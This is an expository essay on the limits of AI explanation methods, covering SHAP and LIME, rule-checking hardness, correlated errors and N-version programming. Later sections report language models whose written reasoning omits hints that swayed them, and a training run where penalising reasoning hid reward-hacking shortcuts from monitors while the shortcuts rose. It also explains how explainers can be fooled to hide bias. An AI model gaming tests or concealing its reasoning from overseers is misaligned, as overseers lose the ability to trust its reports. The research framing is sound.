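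Rudin's objection to simplified explanations clearly holds in one extreme case. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that if a function's outputs are random, any much simpler explanation has a substantial error. It also proves that simple functions have exact explanations that are equally simple. Trained networks are somewhere between random and simple functions. A network with 100 yes-or-no inputs is vastly shorter than a table of its outputs, which would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, so the theorem doesn't rule out an even shorter accurate description.

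### Ranking features that carry the same information

Many users want only a ranking of features by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) shows why such a ranking can be arbitrary when features are correlated. For example, a bank might record an applicant's income and the tax she paid. If it trains two equally accurate networks from different random seeds, one may rely more on income and the other more on tax.

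Suppose the bank wants a single ranking that applies to both networks and puts every feature above or below every other. It must rank income above tax or tax above income, and either order is false for one of the networks. This argument is the full proof, and Caraker and colleagues also checked it in Lean. They call a ranking *complete* if it orders every pair of features, a sense of the word unrelated to attributions adding up.

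The proof is short because it assumes that two such networks exist. How often they do has to be measured, and Caraker and colleagues report unstable SHAP rankings in 68 percent of 77 public data sets. Their formulas for the size of the effect are less reliable. For boosted trees and a correlation of 0.9, the basic formula predicts that the favoured feature is used 5.3 times as often as the other, but the ratio was 1.3 in their own simulation with trees three questions deep.

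Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP values over about 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the average can't separate two features. The average is a reasonable summary of what the training procedure tends to produce, but the applicant's refusal came from only one of those models, and the average may not describe that model.

### Checking a rule for every input

Even for one fixed model, an exact SHAP value can be misleading about which input matters. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no inputs. The numbers in the table are the model's outputs.

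| | Second input = 0 | Second input = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First input = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| First input = 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the case to explain, both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. As long as the first input stays at 1, the second makes no difference. But the SHAP values are 0 for the first input and 0.25 for the second. The first input's value is 0 because two effects cancel out. Learning it before the second input raises the expected output by 0.25, from 0.75 (the average of all four outputs) to 1. Learning it after the second lowers the expected output by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1.

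These values are misleading only for someone who wants to know which input guarantees the output. For that purpose, Létoffé and colleagues replace the average in the Shapley formula with a yes-or-no test, in which *v*(*S*) is 1 if fixing the features in *S* guarantees the output whatever values the other features take, and 0 if not. The first input then gets 1 and the second gets 0. For complex models, their software applies the test only to a sample of cases, so the guarantee covers only that sample.

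Computing exact Shapley values is also NP-hard in general, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes. *Verified SHAP* (2026) offers provable bounds on these values for neural networks. The bounds help with approximation errors, but not with an example like this one, where the exact values are the problem.

A guarantee has to hold for every possible input. This is easy to prove for some rules about the lending network, such as "the bank refuses anyone who owes more than they earn". For such a person, unit 1 gives zero and unit 2 gives a positive number, so the score is below −1. In a larger network, each hidden unit either passes on a value or gives zero. Once we know which units do which, the network is a weighted sum and a computer can check the rule quickly. But the number of possible combinations grows from four with two units to as many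 as 2¹⁰⁰ with 100 units.

Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that checking a rule is *co-NP-complete* for networks of this kind. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, that proof is an exception to the rule. "Complete" means that the problem is also co-NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. There is therefore no fast general method for checking rules unless there is one for every problem in co-NP.

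The hardness proof uses 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies every condition in a list, such as "A or B or not C". Wurm turns the puzzle into a network with an input for each letter and a unit for each condition. The network's output reaches 1 if all the conditions can be satisfied and otherwise stays below 1. The rule "the output is always below 1" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast method for checking rules could also quickly show that such puzzles are unsolvable. Unless P equals NP, which is an open question, no method can check rules for every network in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Wurm shows that it is also co-NP-hard to decide whether a set of rules is free of contradictions, or whether it determines the output for every input.

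These are worst-case results, so a particular network may still be easy to check. An auditor can also accept less than certainty. If she tests a rule on 3,000 random applicants and finds no exception, she can be 95 percent confident that it fails for fewer than one in 1,000 applicants from the same population. That may be enough for a bank, but it gives no protection against someone who searches for the exceptions.

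### How often two methods are wrong together

A bank that compares the lending network with a second method will notice an error only when the two disagree. It will miss false agreement, where both give the same wrong answer. For yes-or-no decisions, how often this happens can be calculated from three numbers.

Let *E*₁ be 1 when the first method is wrong about a case and 0 when it is right, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the second. Their averages are the error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The product *E*₁*E*₂ is 1 only when both methods are wrong. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same answer, so the average of this product is the false-agreement rate. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which means that

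false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + covariance.

The error correlation *r* is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Therefore

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The rate at which both methods are wrong can't be higher than the smaller of their individual error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula and limit for pairs of language models that judge whether claims are true.

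Suppose a model is wrong in 10 percent of cases and the check in 5 percent. If their errors are independent, *r* is 0 and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 percent of cases. With a correlation of 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 2 percentage points. The limit is 5 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.69. A correlation of 1 would require equal error rates. Here are the results for 10,000 cases:

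| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 50 | 246 | 500 |
| Both right | 8,550 | 8,746 | 9,000 |
| Disagreement | 1,400 | 1,008 | 500 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 99.4% | 97.3% | 94.7% |
| Coverage (share of the model's errors caught) | 95% | 75% | 50% |

The model alone is right 90 percent of the time. When it and the check agree, the answer is right 99.4 percent of the time if their errors are independent (8,550 of 8,600 agreed answers) and 97.3 percent of the time if the correlation is 0.3. An agreed answer is nearly five times as likely to be wrong in the second case. At the upper limit of the correlation, an agreed answer is slightly less reliable than the check's answers are overall, and the check is right whenever the two disagree, so the bank would do better to use the check alone.

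Gorbett and colleagues calculate coverage differently, as the share of the more accurate method's errors that the other method exposes. In this example the more accurate method is the check, so coverage would be 90, 51 and 0 percent.

Correlated errors also reduce the number of disagreements from 1,400 to 1,008, which makes the system look better to anyone who sees only the disagreements. A bank that judged its check by how few disagreements it found would therefore prefer the worse system.

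A much less accurate check can be equally useful if its errors are independent. If the check were wrong 20 percent of the time and the two methods' errors were uncorrelated, both would be wrong in 2 percent of cases, and an agreed answer would again be right 97.3 percent of the time, but the bank would have to sort out 2,600 disagreements instead of 1,008.

### Why separately built programs fail together

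Building two methods separately is usually not enough to make their errors independent. Software engineers relied on this approach in *N-version programming*, where separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system compares the outputs. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a theoretical analysis, published by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985, that shows why programs written separately still tend to fail together.

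Their argument starts from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a program fails on input *x* if its team is picked at random. Two teams that never communicate both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the rate for independent failures. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so the teams' failures are correlated across all inputs even though they are independent on each single input.

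Suppose 10 percent of loan applications are hard, and any program has a 55 percent chance of misjudging a hard one and a 5 percent chance of misjudging any other. Two teams each write a program without copying from the other. Each program is wrong on 10 percent of applications. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 percent. But both are more likely to err on the hard applications, so they are both wrong on 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25 percent, and the correlation between their errors is 0.25.

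Littlewood and Miller refined the theory in 1989 by allowing the two methods to find different inputs hard. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties for methods A and B, then

average of θ_A × θ_B = *p*_A × *p*_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose method A relies on payslips and is less accurate for self-employed applicants, while method B relies on bank transactions and is less accurate for people who mostly use cash. Suppose also that each group makes up 10 percent of applications and that the groups don't overlap. If each method has an error rate of 55 percent for its hard group and 5 percent for everyone else, as before, both are wrong in only 0.75 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent.

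In the extreme case, one method makes only false approvals and the other only false refusals. They can never both be wrong about the same application, because one would have to approve it and the other refuse it, and only one of those decisions can be wrong. Bishop reports similar pairs of software faults, in which one fault always produced a wrong "1" and the other a wrong "0".

The theory supports deliberately choosing methods that differ, but the benefit depends on different inputs being hard for each method. Two methods can use different algorithms and still both do poorly on a blurred photograph.

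Bishop also explains how a program's structure can correlate failures whose internal causes are independent. Suppose two programs refuse a loan if any one of many conditions is true, and each program has a fault that wrongly makes one condition true in 5 percent of cases. The fault changes the decision only when all the other conditions are false, say in 10 percent of cases, so each program gives a wrong refusal 0.5 percent of the time. If these wrong refusals were independent, both programs would fail together in 0.0025 percent of cases. The true rate is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.025 percent, which is ten times as high, because the other conditions hide or expose both faults on the same applications.

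### The number that theorems can't supply

None of these results gives the size of the correlation between a real pair of methods. Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that it is positive when difficulty varies, but someone still has to find out how much difficulty varies. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of around 0.25 to 0.4 for pairs of language models, but the correlation can be quite different for other methods and tasks.

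If two methods have error rates of 10 and 5 percent, the correlation between their errors is fairly easy to measure when the correct answers are known. In 1,000 cases, the bank should expect both methods to be wrong about five times if their errors are independent and about 25 times if the correlation is 0.3. Getting the correct answers is harder, especially for applicants the bank refused.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They ask two models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs, and in six of those ten they also both accept the true claim. The contradictions prove a false-agreement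 rate of at least 6 percent, while the actual rate is 10 percent. The method misses the other four shared errors because at least one model rejected the true claim in each of those pairs. If the models never contradicted themselves, the lower bound would be zero, however many errors they shared.

Even when the correct answers are known, measuring a failure rate by testing becomes impractical if failures must be extremely rare. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers three programs that run once a second and vote, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing per run. If their failures are independent, the chance of a system failure is about one in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. To rule out the higher figures, engineers would have to show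 that joint failures are as rare as system failures are required to be. For a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, Butler and Finelli calculate that a test would take more than a million years on average to produce a single failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

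## Tests of explanation methods against known answers

The theorems about attributions describe the worst case, so a method that fails there may still work on most real models. Testing whether it does requires a correct explanation to compare with the method's output. For a black box, the correct explanation is what the model actually based its decision on, which nobody knows. A plausible explanation isn't enough, because a heat map centred on the dog in a photograph looks right even if the network recognized the dog by its lead.

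Researchers test explanation methods by building cases where they already know part of the answer. For example, they explain a model that people can read, erase what a network has learned, or plant a bias and see whether the explanation reveals it.

### Explaining a model that people can read

An additive model shows exactly how much each input contributes to each prediction. Researchers can treat such a model as a black box, run an explanation method on it, and compare the result with the known contributions.

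*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* tested LIME and Kernel SHAP this way on a model that estimates from survey answers whether a person has ever had a heart attack. Each method ranked the inputs by importance across the respondents, and the team compared these rankings with the exact one. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of inputs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.

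| | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 samples | 0.724 | 14% |
| Kernel SHAP, 500 samples | 0.870 | 6.5% |
| LIME, at its plateau | 0.626 | 19% |

Kernel SHAP kept improving with more samples, but LIME levelled off. The Jaccard index between LIME's ten strongest inputs and the true ten was 0.45, so 45 percent of the inputs that appeared on either list appeared on both. This means LIME identified about six of the ten correctly, although the study describes it as misidentifying roughly half.

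Part of LIME's shortfall may come from what it measures. If a model adds two points for everyone over 50, age contributes two points to a 70-year-old's score. But the score wouldn't change if he were 69 or 71, so LIME with a narrow neighbourhood would correctly give age a coefficient near zero. SHAP values are much closer in definition to the terms of an additive model, so the test was easier for Kernel SHAP.

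The team also compared the additive model's exact ranking with SHAP values for a different model, a set of boosted trees. τ rose no higher than 0.884, even with 10,000 samples. The two models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.99, but the models could have used the inputs differently, so the imperfect agreement could reflect real differences between them as well as errors in the explanation.

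All these scores are for rankings over many people, in which errors about individuals can cancel out. The explanation given to a single loan applicant could be much worse than the average suggests. Additive models are also about the easiest kind to explain, so poor results on them are a bad sign for a method, but a method could do well on them and still fail on a neural network with many interactions.

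### Erasing what the network has learned

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests saliency maps by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, which erases what the network learned. If a map looks the same afterwards, it can't describe how the trained network made its decision.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of Inception v3, a photograph classifier, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM's heat maps changed, but the maps from *guided backpropagation* hardly did. This method computes gradients but sets negative values to zero as they pass back through the network, which produces crisp pictures. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

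In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Yet the integrated gradients map for a handwritten zero still showed a zero, and an analyst could easily have accepted it as a real explanation.

An invented picture of four pixels shows how this happens. With a black baseline, integrated gradients multiply each pixel's brightness by an average gradient.

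| | Background | Background | Digit | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average gradient, trained network | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Attribution, trained network | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Average gradient, random network | −1 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Attribution, random network | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 |

The black background pixels get zero attribution from any network, so a map that shows only the size of each attribution will highlight the digit for both networks, even though both signs have flipped. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same pattern in real maps. The maps stayed similar when they ignored the signs, but when they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

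According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed both tests. The tests became standard for new methods, but later work found problems with them.

A useless method can pass these checks, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that turned the weights into random-looking dots would produce a completely different pattern for a randomized network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that noisy methods can score well for this reason. It also found that randomizing the top layers changes some statistics of the network's activity only slightly. A faithful map should therefore keep some resemblance to the original, and the test would count that against it.

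The result can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested the importance maps that a medical image model produces as part of its prediction. The maps from before and after randomization had a cosine similarity, which compares all the values in two maps at once, of 0.963 out of 1, so they seemed to clearly fail the test. But they seemed to clearly pass when judged by their top tenth of patches, which overlapped by only 10.9 percent, about what chance would produce.

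LIME and Kernel SHAP give sensible results when a model is fully randomized. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that both gave every part of a picture the same value when a photograph classifier had random weights, because its output no longer depended on any part.

### Comparing explanations of one prediction

When researchers have no correct answer to compare against, they can still check whether several methods explain the same prediction in the same way. In a retinal scan example from *qZACH-ViT*, gradient methods and methods that cover up parts of the image emphasized a narrow region low in the scan, while Grad-CAM and the model's built-in map spread the importance much more widely.

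A doctor who saw only one of these maps wouldn't know that another method would have highlighted a different area. But since the methods measure different things, their disagreement doesn't show that any map is wrong. Agreement between methods is also only weak evidence that their explanations are right. For example, LIME and Kernel SHAP both rely on the model's outputs for altered copies of a case, so if those copies are misleading, both explanations will probably be wrong in the same way.

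*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes *insertion curves*, which compare explanation methods by restoring the features of a blurred picture in each method's order of importance. If the order is right, the model's original prediction should return quickly. However, a half-restored picture is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's output may depend on the blur as much as on the features. In *qZACH-ViT*, two methods did well on tests that altered the picture, but their maps hardly changed, as measured by cosine similarity, when the model's weights were random, so the paper treats their good scores with caution.

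### A biased model with a harmless explanation

In the tests described so far, nobody tried to fool the explanation method, but a bank that discriminates illegally has a motive to do so. Popoola and Sheppard's (2026) survey of more than 300 publications, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes work from 2020 in which Slack and colleagues showed that developers can deceive both LIME and SHAP.

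The trick works because a developer can train a small classifier to recognize the impossible cases among the altered copies, like the toddler with a mortgage. A bank's software could then refuse real applicants from one district but decide by income whenever a file looks artificial. LIME runs the software mostly on artificial files, so income would appear to drive the decisions. If the classifier recognizes 90 percent of the copies, changing the district affects the decision for only about a tenth of them, and the district's coefficient shrinks to roughly a tenth of its true size.

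In this test, the known answer is the bias that the experimenters built into the model. Their result shows that an explanation that reveals no bias doesn't prove a model is unbiased if its owner had a reason to hide something. It doesn't show how often owners hide bias, and it gives no reason to think that honest developers get false explanations.

A bank could also deceive an auditor without changing its model. Popoola and Sheppard use the term *fairwashing* for building a stand-in model that looks fair to someone who inspects explanations. The bank may have many stand-ins to choose from, since the trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a single model differed considerably. If several such trees imitated the bank's model about equally well, the bank could publish one that doesn't use the district.

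Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc methods can't certify that a model's reasoning is fair. An auditor who can run the model has other options, such as comparing refusal rates in different districts among real applicants with similar incomes and debts. Because the applications are real, the model would treat them as it treats any others. The comparison wouldn't explain any single refusal, but it would show the pattern across districts.

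### Correlated inputs

Explanations can also go wrong without any deception, because inputs are correlated. Cickovic and Serafino tested this in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on a blog for Bank of England staff. They generated two artificial data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, and made the outcome a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The inputs were independent in one set and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median correlation of about 0.20.

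Cickovic and Serafino trained a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network on each data set. They then ranked the inputs with LIME, SHAP and two simpler methods, permutation importance and partial dependence. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy drops when the values of one input are shuffled between cases. Partial dependence tracks the average prediction as one input varies. They compared each ranking with the weights used to generate the outcome, and repeated the experiment 500 times.

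With independent inputs, every method's ranking had a rank correlation near 1 with the true ranking. With correlated inputs, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had a negative rank correlation. The methods sometimes ranked inputs from the true top three outside the top ten.

This is a large drop for such mild correlations, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, because the true ranking describes how Cickovic and Serafino made the data, while a faithful explanation describes what the trained model does. Suppose income determines repayment in the artificial data, but a network learns to use tax paid because it is correlated with income. An explanation that ranks tax first would be correct about the network but would count as wrong in this test. The linear regression could have helped to separate the model's errors from the explanation's, since its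 fitted weights can be read directly, but the post doesn't report how close those weights were to the true ones.

The result matters most to people who use explanations to learn about the world. An economist who reads a SHAP ranking as a list of what causes defaults could be badly wrong, whether the error comes from SHAP or the model.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

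Because researchers can't read the true reasons for a language model's answer, they test its explanations by adding a reason themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "I think the answer is C, but I'm not sure." If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

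A model's written reasoning often omits a clue that influenced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews an early test of this on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, in which the clue was the order of the answer options. The models often chose the option that the order favoured, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on some tasks. Their reasoning never mentioned the order and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers. Those models are long out of date, but models trained to reason at length still have this problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models acknowledged using a hint less than 20 percent of the time.

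Such percentages depend on which cases the researchers count. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) always used the correct answer as the hint, and included only cases in which the model was wrong without the hint, was right with it, and never mentioned it. These cases are useful for testing whether software can detect unfaithful reasoning, but they can't show how common it is. They also separate whether an answer is right from whether its explanation is faithful, since every answer is right and every explanation omits the hint.

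Chance also complicates the count, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model picks C 10 percent of the time without a hint and 40 percent of the time with one. Up to a quarter of the C answers it gives with the hint might have come up anyway, and reasoning that leaves out the hint isn't necessarily wrong for those answers. Researchers can estimate this share only by asking each question many times.

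Many models write their reasoning in a separate channel before answering the user. If a model acknowledges a hint only in its reasoning, a user who sees only the answer can miss the acknowledgement. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two channels in 10,506 cases where 12 open-weight models had followed a misleading hint.

Planted hints are artificial, so a model could handle them differently from ordinary influences. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead tests for unfaithful reasoning by changing parts of ordinary prompts and rerunning the model. In one example, a model's reasoning attributed a choice to the popularity of the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb*. Replacing the cartoon with an obscure show would test whether popularity affected the choice. The paper also cites a simpler method that checks for contradictions. Some leading models answered yes both when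 asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, so at least one of the two arguments must be faulty.

Written reasoning can still be a good guide when the model needs it to get the answer. Researchers can test whether it does by cutting the reasoning short or inserting an error, and seeing whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model wasn't relying on that part of the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. It also cites a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* adds that in some mathematics problems, the written steps contain an error that the model corrects without saying so, so the correct answer doesn't follow from the steps.

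A reader should probably trust the reasoning more for a long calculation than for a quick judgement, such as whether an applicant seems reliable, but loan officers and doctors often ask for quick judgements.

### Penalizing what the reasoning says

Developers may be tempted to train a model not to write reasoning that reveals bad behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which Google did this by accident because a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected results.

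According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning left out rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

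If the 26 percent increase reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring the run by reading the reasoning would have seen slightly fewer shortcuts, even though the total had risen.

This was one small run, and the figures could differ for a large model. But it is more worrying than the hint tests because it shows that ordinary training can make an explanation less faithful without anyone intending it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite it as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

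### Tools that put internal activity into words

Written reasoning may also become less useful as models need it less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If tools that read a model's internal activity work, this makes them more valuable.

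In the same update, published on December 3, 2026, Lindsey says Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and the company already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

In an outside test reported in *Would this change your answer?*, however, interpretability tools gave no improvement when researchers used them to help explain a model's behaviour. The result was the same in a second test on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with its reasoning switched on. This doesn't contradict Anthropic, because a monitor can be worth running if it sometimes catches a problem that the written reasoning leaves out, even if it can't explain most decisions. Anthropic also works with much larger models and its own tools.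 But the outside test is more relevant to someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer.

### Better sampling, margins of error and explanation cards

Several of these failures have partial remedies. Methods such as GLIME and BayesLIME aim to make LIME's explanations vary less between runs by choosing or weighting the altered copies more carefully. Chugh and colleagues' method also reports margins of error, and it produced more repeatable explanations than GLIME and BayesLIME in tests on data including credit, income and criminal justice records.

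Chugh and colleagues list four sources of uncertainty in such explanations: the limited number of copies, the random choice of copies, noise in the model's outputs, and the surrogate's failure to match the model. More copies reduce the first two but can't fix the last. For the first loan applicant, LIME's coefficient for debt was −2 or −1.5 depending on the neighbourhood, and even a tiny margin of error around each number wouldn't help her choose between them. Chugh and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the true coefficients, but they assume that the black box behaves like a weighted sum near the case.

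Margins of error for explanations also need testing. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) adapts the randomization test to do this. As researchers randomize more of a network's weights, the stated uncertainty of its explanations should increase. If it doesn't, users can learn little about the network from the margin of error.

Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping correlated inputs under headings such as credit behaviour and reporting one importance for each group. This avoids an arbitrary choice between inputs such as income and tax paid. But they admit that when many inputs overlap, defining sensible groups can take substantial research.

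The most practical proposal may be the explanation card, in which the provider states what a user can safely conclude. Günther and colleagues' card for loan applicants gives the conditions under which a counterfactual remains valid. Their card for SHAP uses a direct test. To explain a 43-year-old patient's heart disease prediction, the software takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each patient's age with everything else fixed, and records how the prediction changes. It then plots the largest and smallest changes as two lines around the SHAP values. According to the card, the doctor can read the plot as the approximate effect of age for patients like this one only if the lines are close together.

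Behind this is a theorem about how close the model is to an additive one. Fix one feature and let the others vary among similar patients. If the feature's SHAP value then has an average variance of at most ε, and the same is true of all *d* features, an additive model can imitate the real one in that neighbourhood with

mean squared error ≤ *d*² × ε.

With 10 features and an ε of 0.0001, the mean squared error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of up to 0.1, or 10 percentage points for a predicted probability. SHAP values therefore have to be very stable before this guarantee is useful.

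Günther and colleagues don't promise that a card will make every explanation usable. Complex models often contain strong interactions, and for those the card will only mark the plot as unusable, which is still better than a plot with no warning. The provider writes the card, which is an obvious weakness. An applicant can't check it without access to the model, so a bank that would fake an explanation could fake the card as well.

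Researchers are also trying to train models to write more faithful reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) proposes one such method and gives examples in which the reasoning refers to the hint more openly. In one, a model that had correctly answered 1 to a number puzzle changed its answer to 0 after a hint, and its reasoning included the words "Considering the given answer of 0". The model still followed the hint to a wrong answer, but its more faithful reasoning lets the reader see that the hint needs checking.

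### Debugging with approximate explanations

When a developer is looking for faults in her own model, an explanation only has to help her decide what to test next. For example, LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier listed "Posting" and "Host". She can delete such words from the text and run the classifier again. The second run provides the evidence, so it matters little whether LIME's coefficients were exact. She also has no reason to deceive herself, so planted explanations aren't a problem.

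The developer loses a few minutes to each false lead, but missing a fault is more serious. If a faulty input is one of the ten that matter most, and LIME does as well as it did on the heart attack model, the input will be in LIME's top ten only about 60 percent of the time. The developer can reasonably act on a suspicious input that LIME finds, but finding none is not enough reason to release the model.

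## Experiments on whether independent checks fail separately

Researchers have to run two methods and count how often both are wrong about the same cases, because nobody can calculate this in advance. Software engineers did this long before anyone used one neural network to check another. They wanted to know whether a vote among several separately written programs would protect aircraft and reactors from programming errors.

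### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known experiment. Twenty-seven students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. It also had to produce 240 intermediate yes-or-no results, some of which depended on conditions such as whether a set of radar points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

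Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program, which had already gone through several million tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. Given each program's failure rate, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests if their failures had been independent. They failed together on 1,255 tests, ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once on two of those tests. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be explained by chance.

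About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, one way to test whether three points lie on a straight line is to check whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times, but another 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. The first program still failed every time the second did.

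A shared mistake doesn't always have this effect. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds. This mistake made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but it caused joint failures on only eight tests.

Similar teaching doesn't seem to explain the shared faults, since each of them appeared in programs from both universities. Experience didn't prevent them either. The student with the most real-time programming experience, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several of the shared faults.

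### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to these conclusions. Around 1990, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis called the students' work a "casual programming process", and his former student Mark Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for software on which lives depend. Both argued that a more disciplined process would have given a different result. Knight and Leveson replied that no experiment had shown this. They also pointed out that their programs were more reliable than those in their critics' studies for which failure rates existed, including an earlier study by John Kelly, another of the critics. NASA later organized an experiment with 20 programs, using a development method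 close to the one the critics recommended. The team, which included Kelly, also found that failures were not independent.

| Experiment | Programs | Failure rate of an average program | Failure rate of three programs that vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |
| NASA | 20 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| Kelly | 18 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Kelly's figures may look worse than they should, because he tested on only 100 inputs and may have chosen difficult ones.

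The critics also thought the task was too small for the programs to differ much. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 pages in an experiment Avizienis ran later. Knight and Leveson said the later specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less freedom. Both tasks were small by industrial standards, and Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other programs.

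Joseph pointed out that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the failing programs agree on it, and two programs can fail the same test in different ways. But a system also fails if it gives no answer when it should. Knight and Leveson also cite a repeat of the vote, taken separately on each of the 241 yes-or-no results, that had the same outcome.

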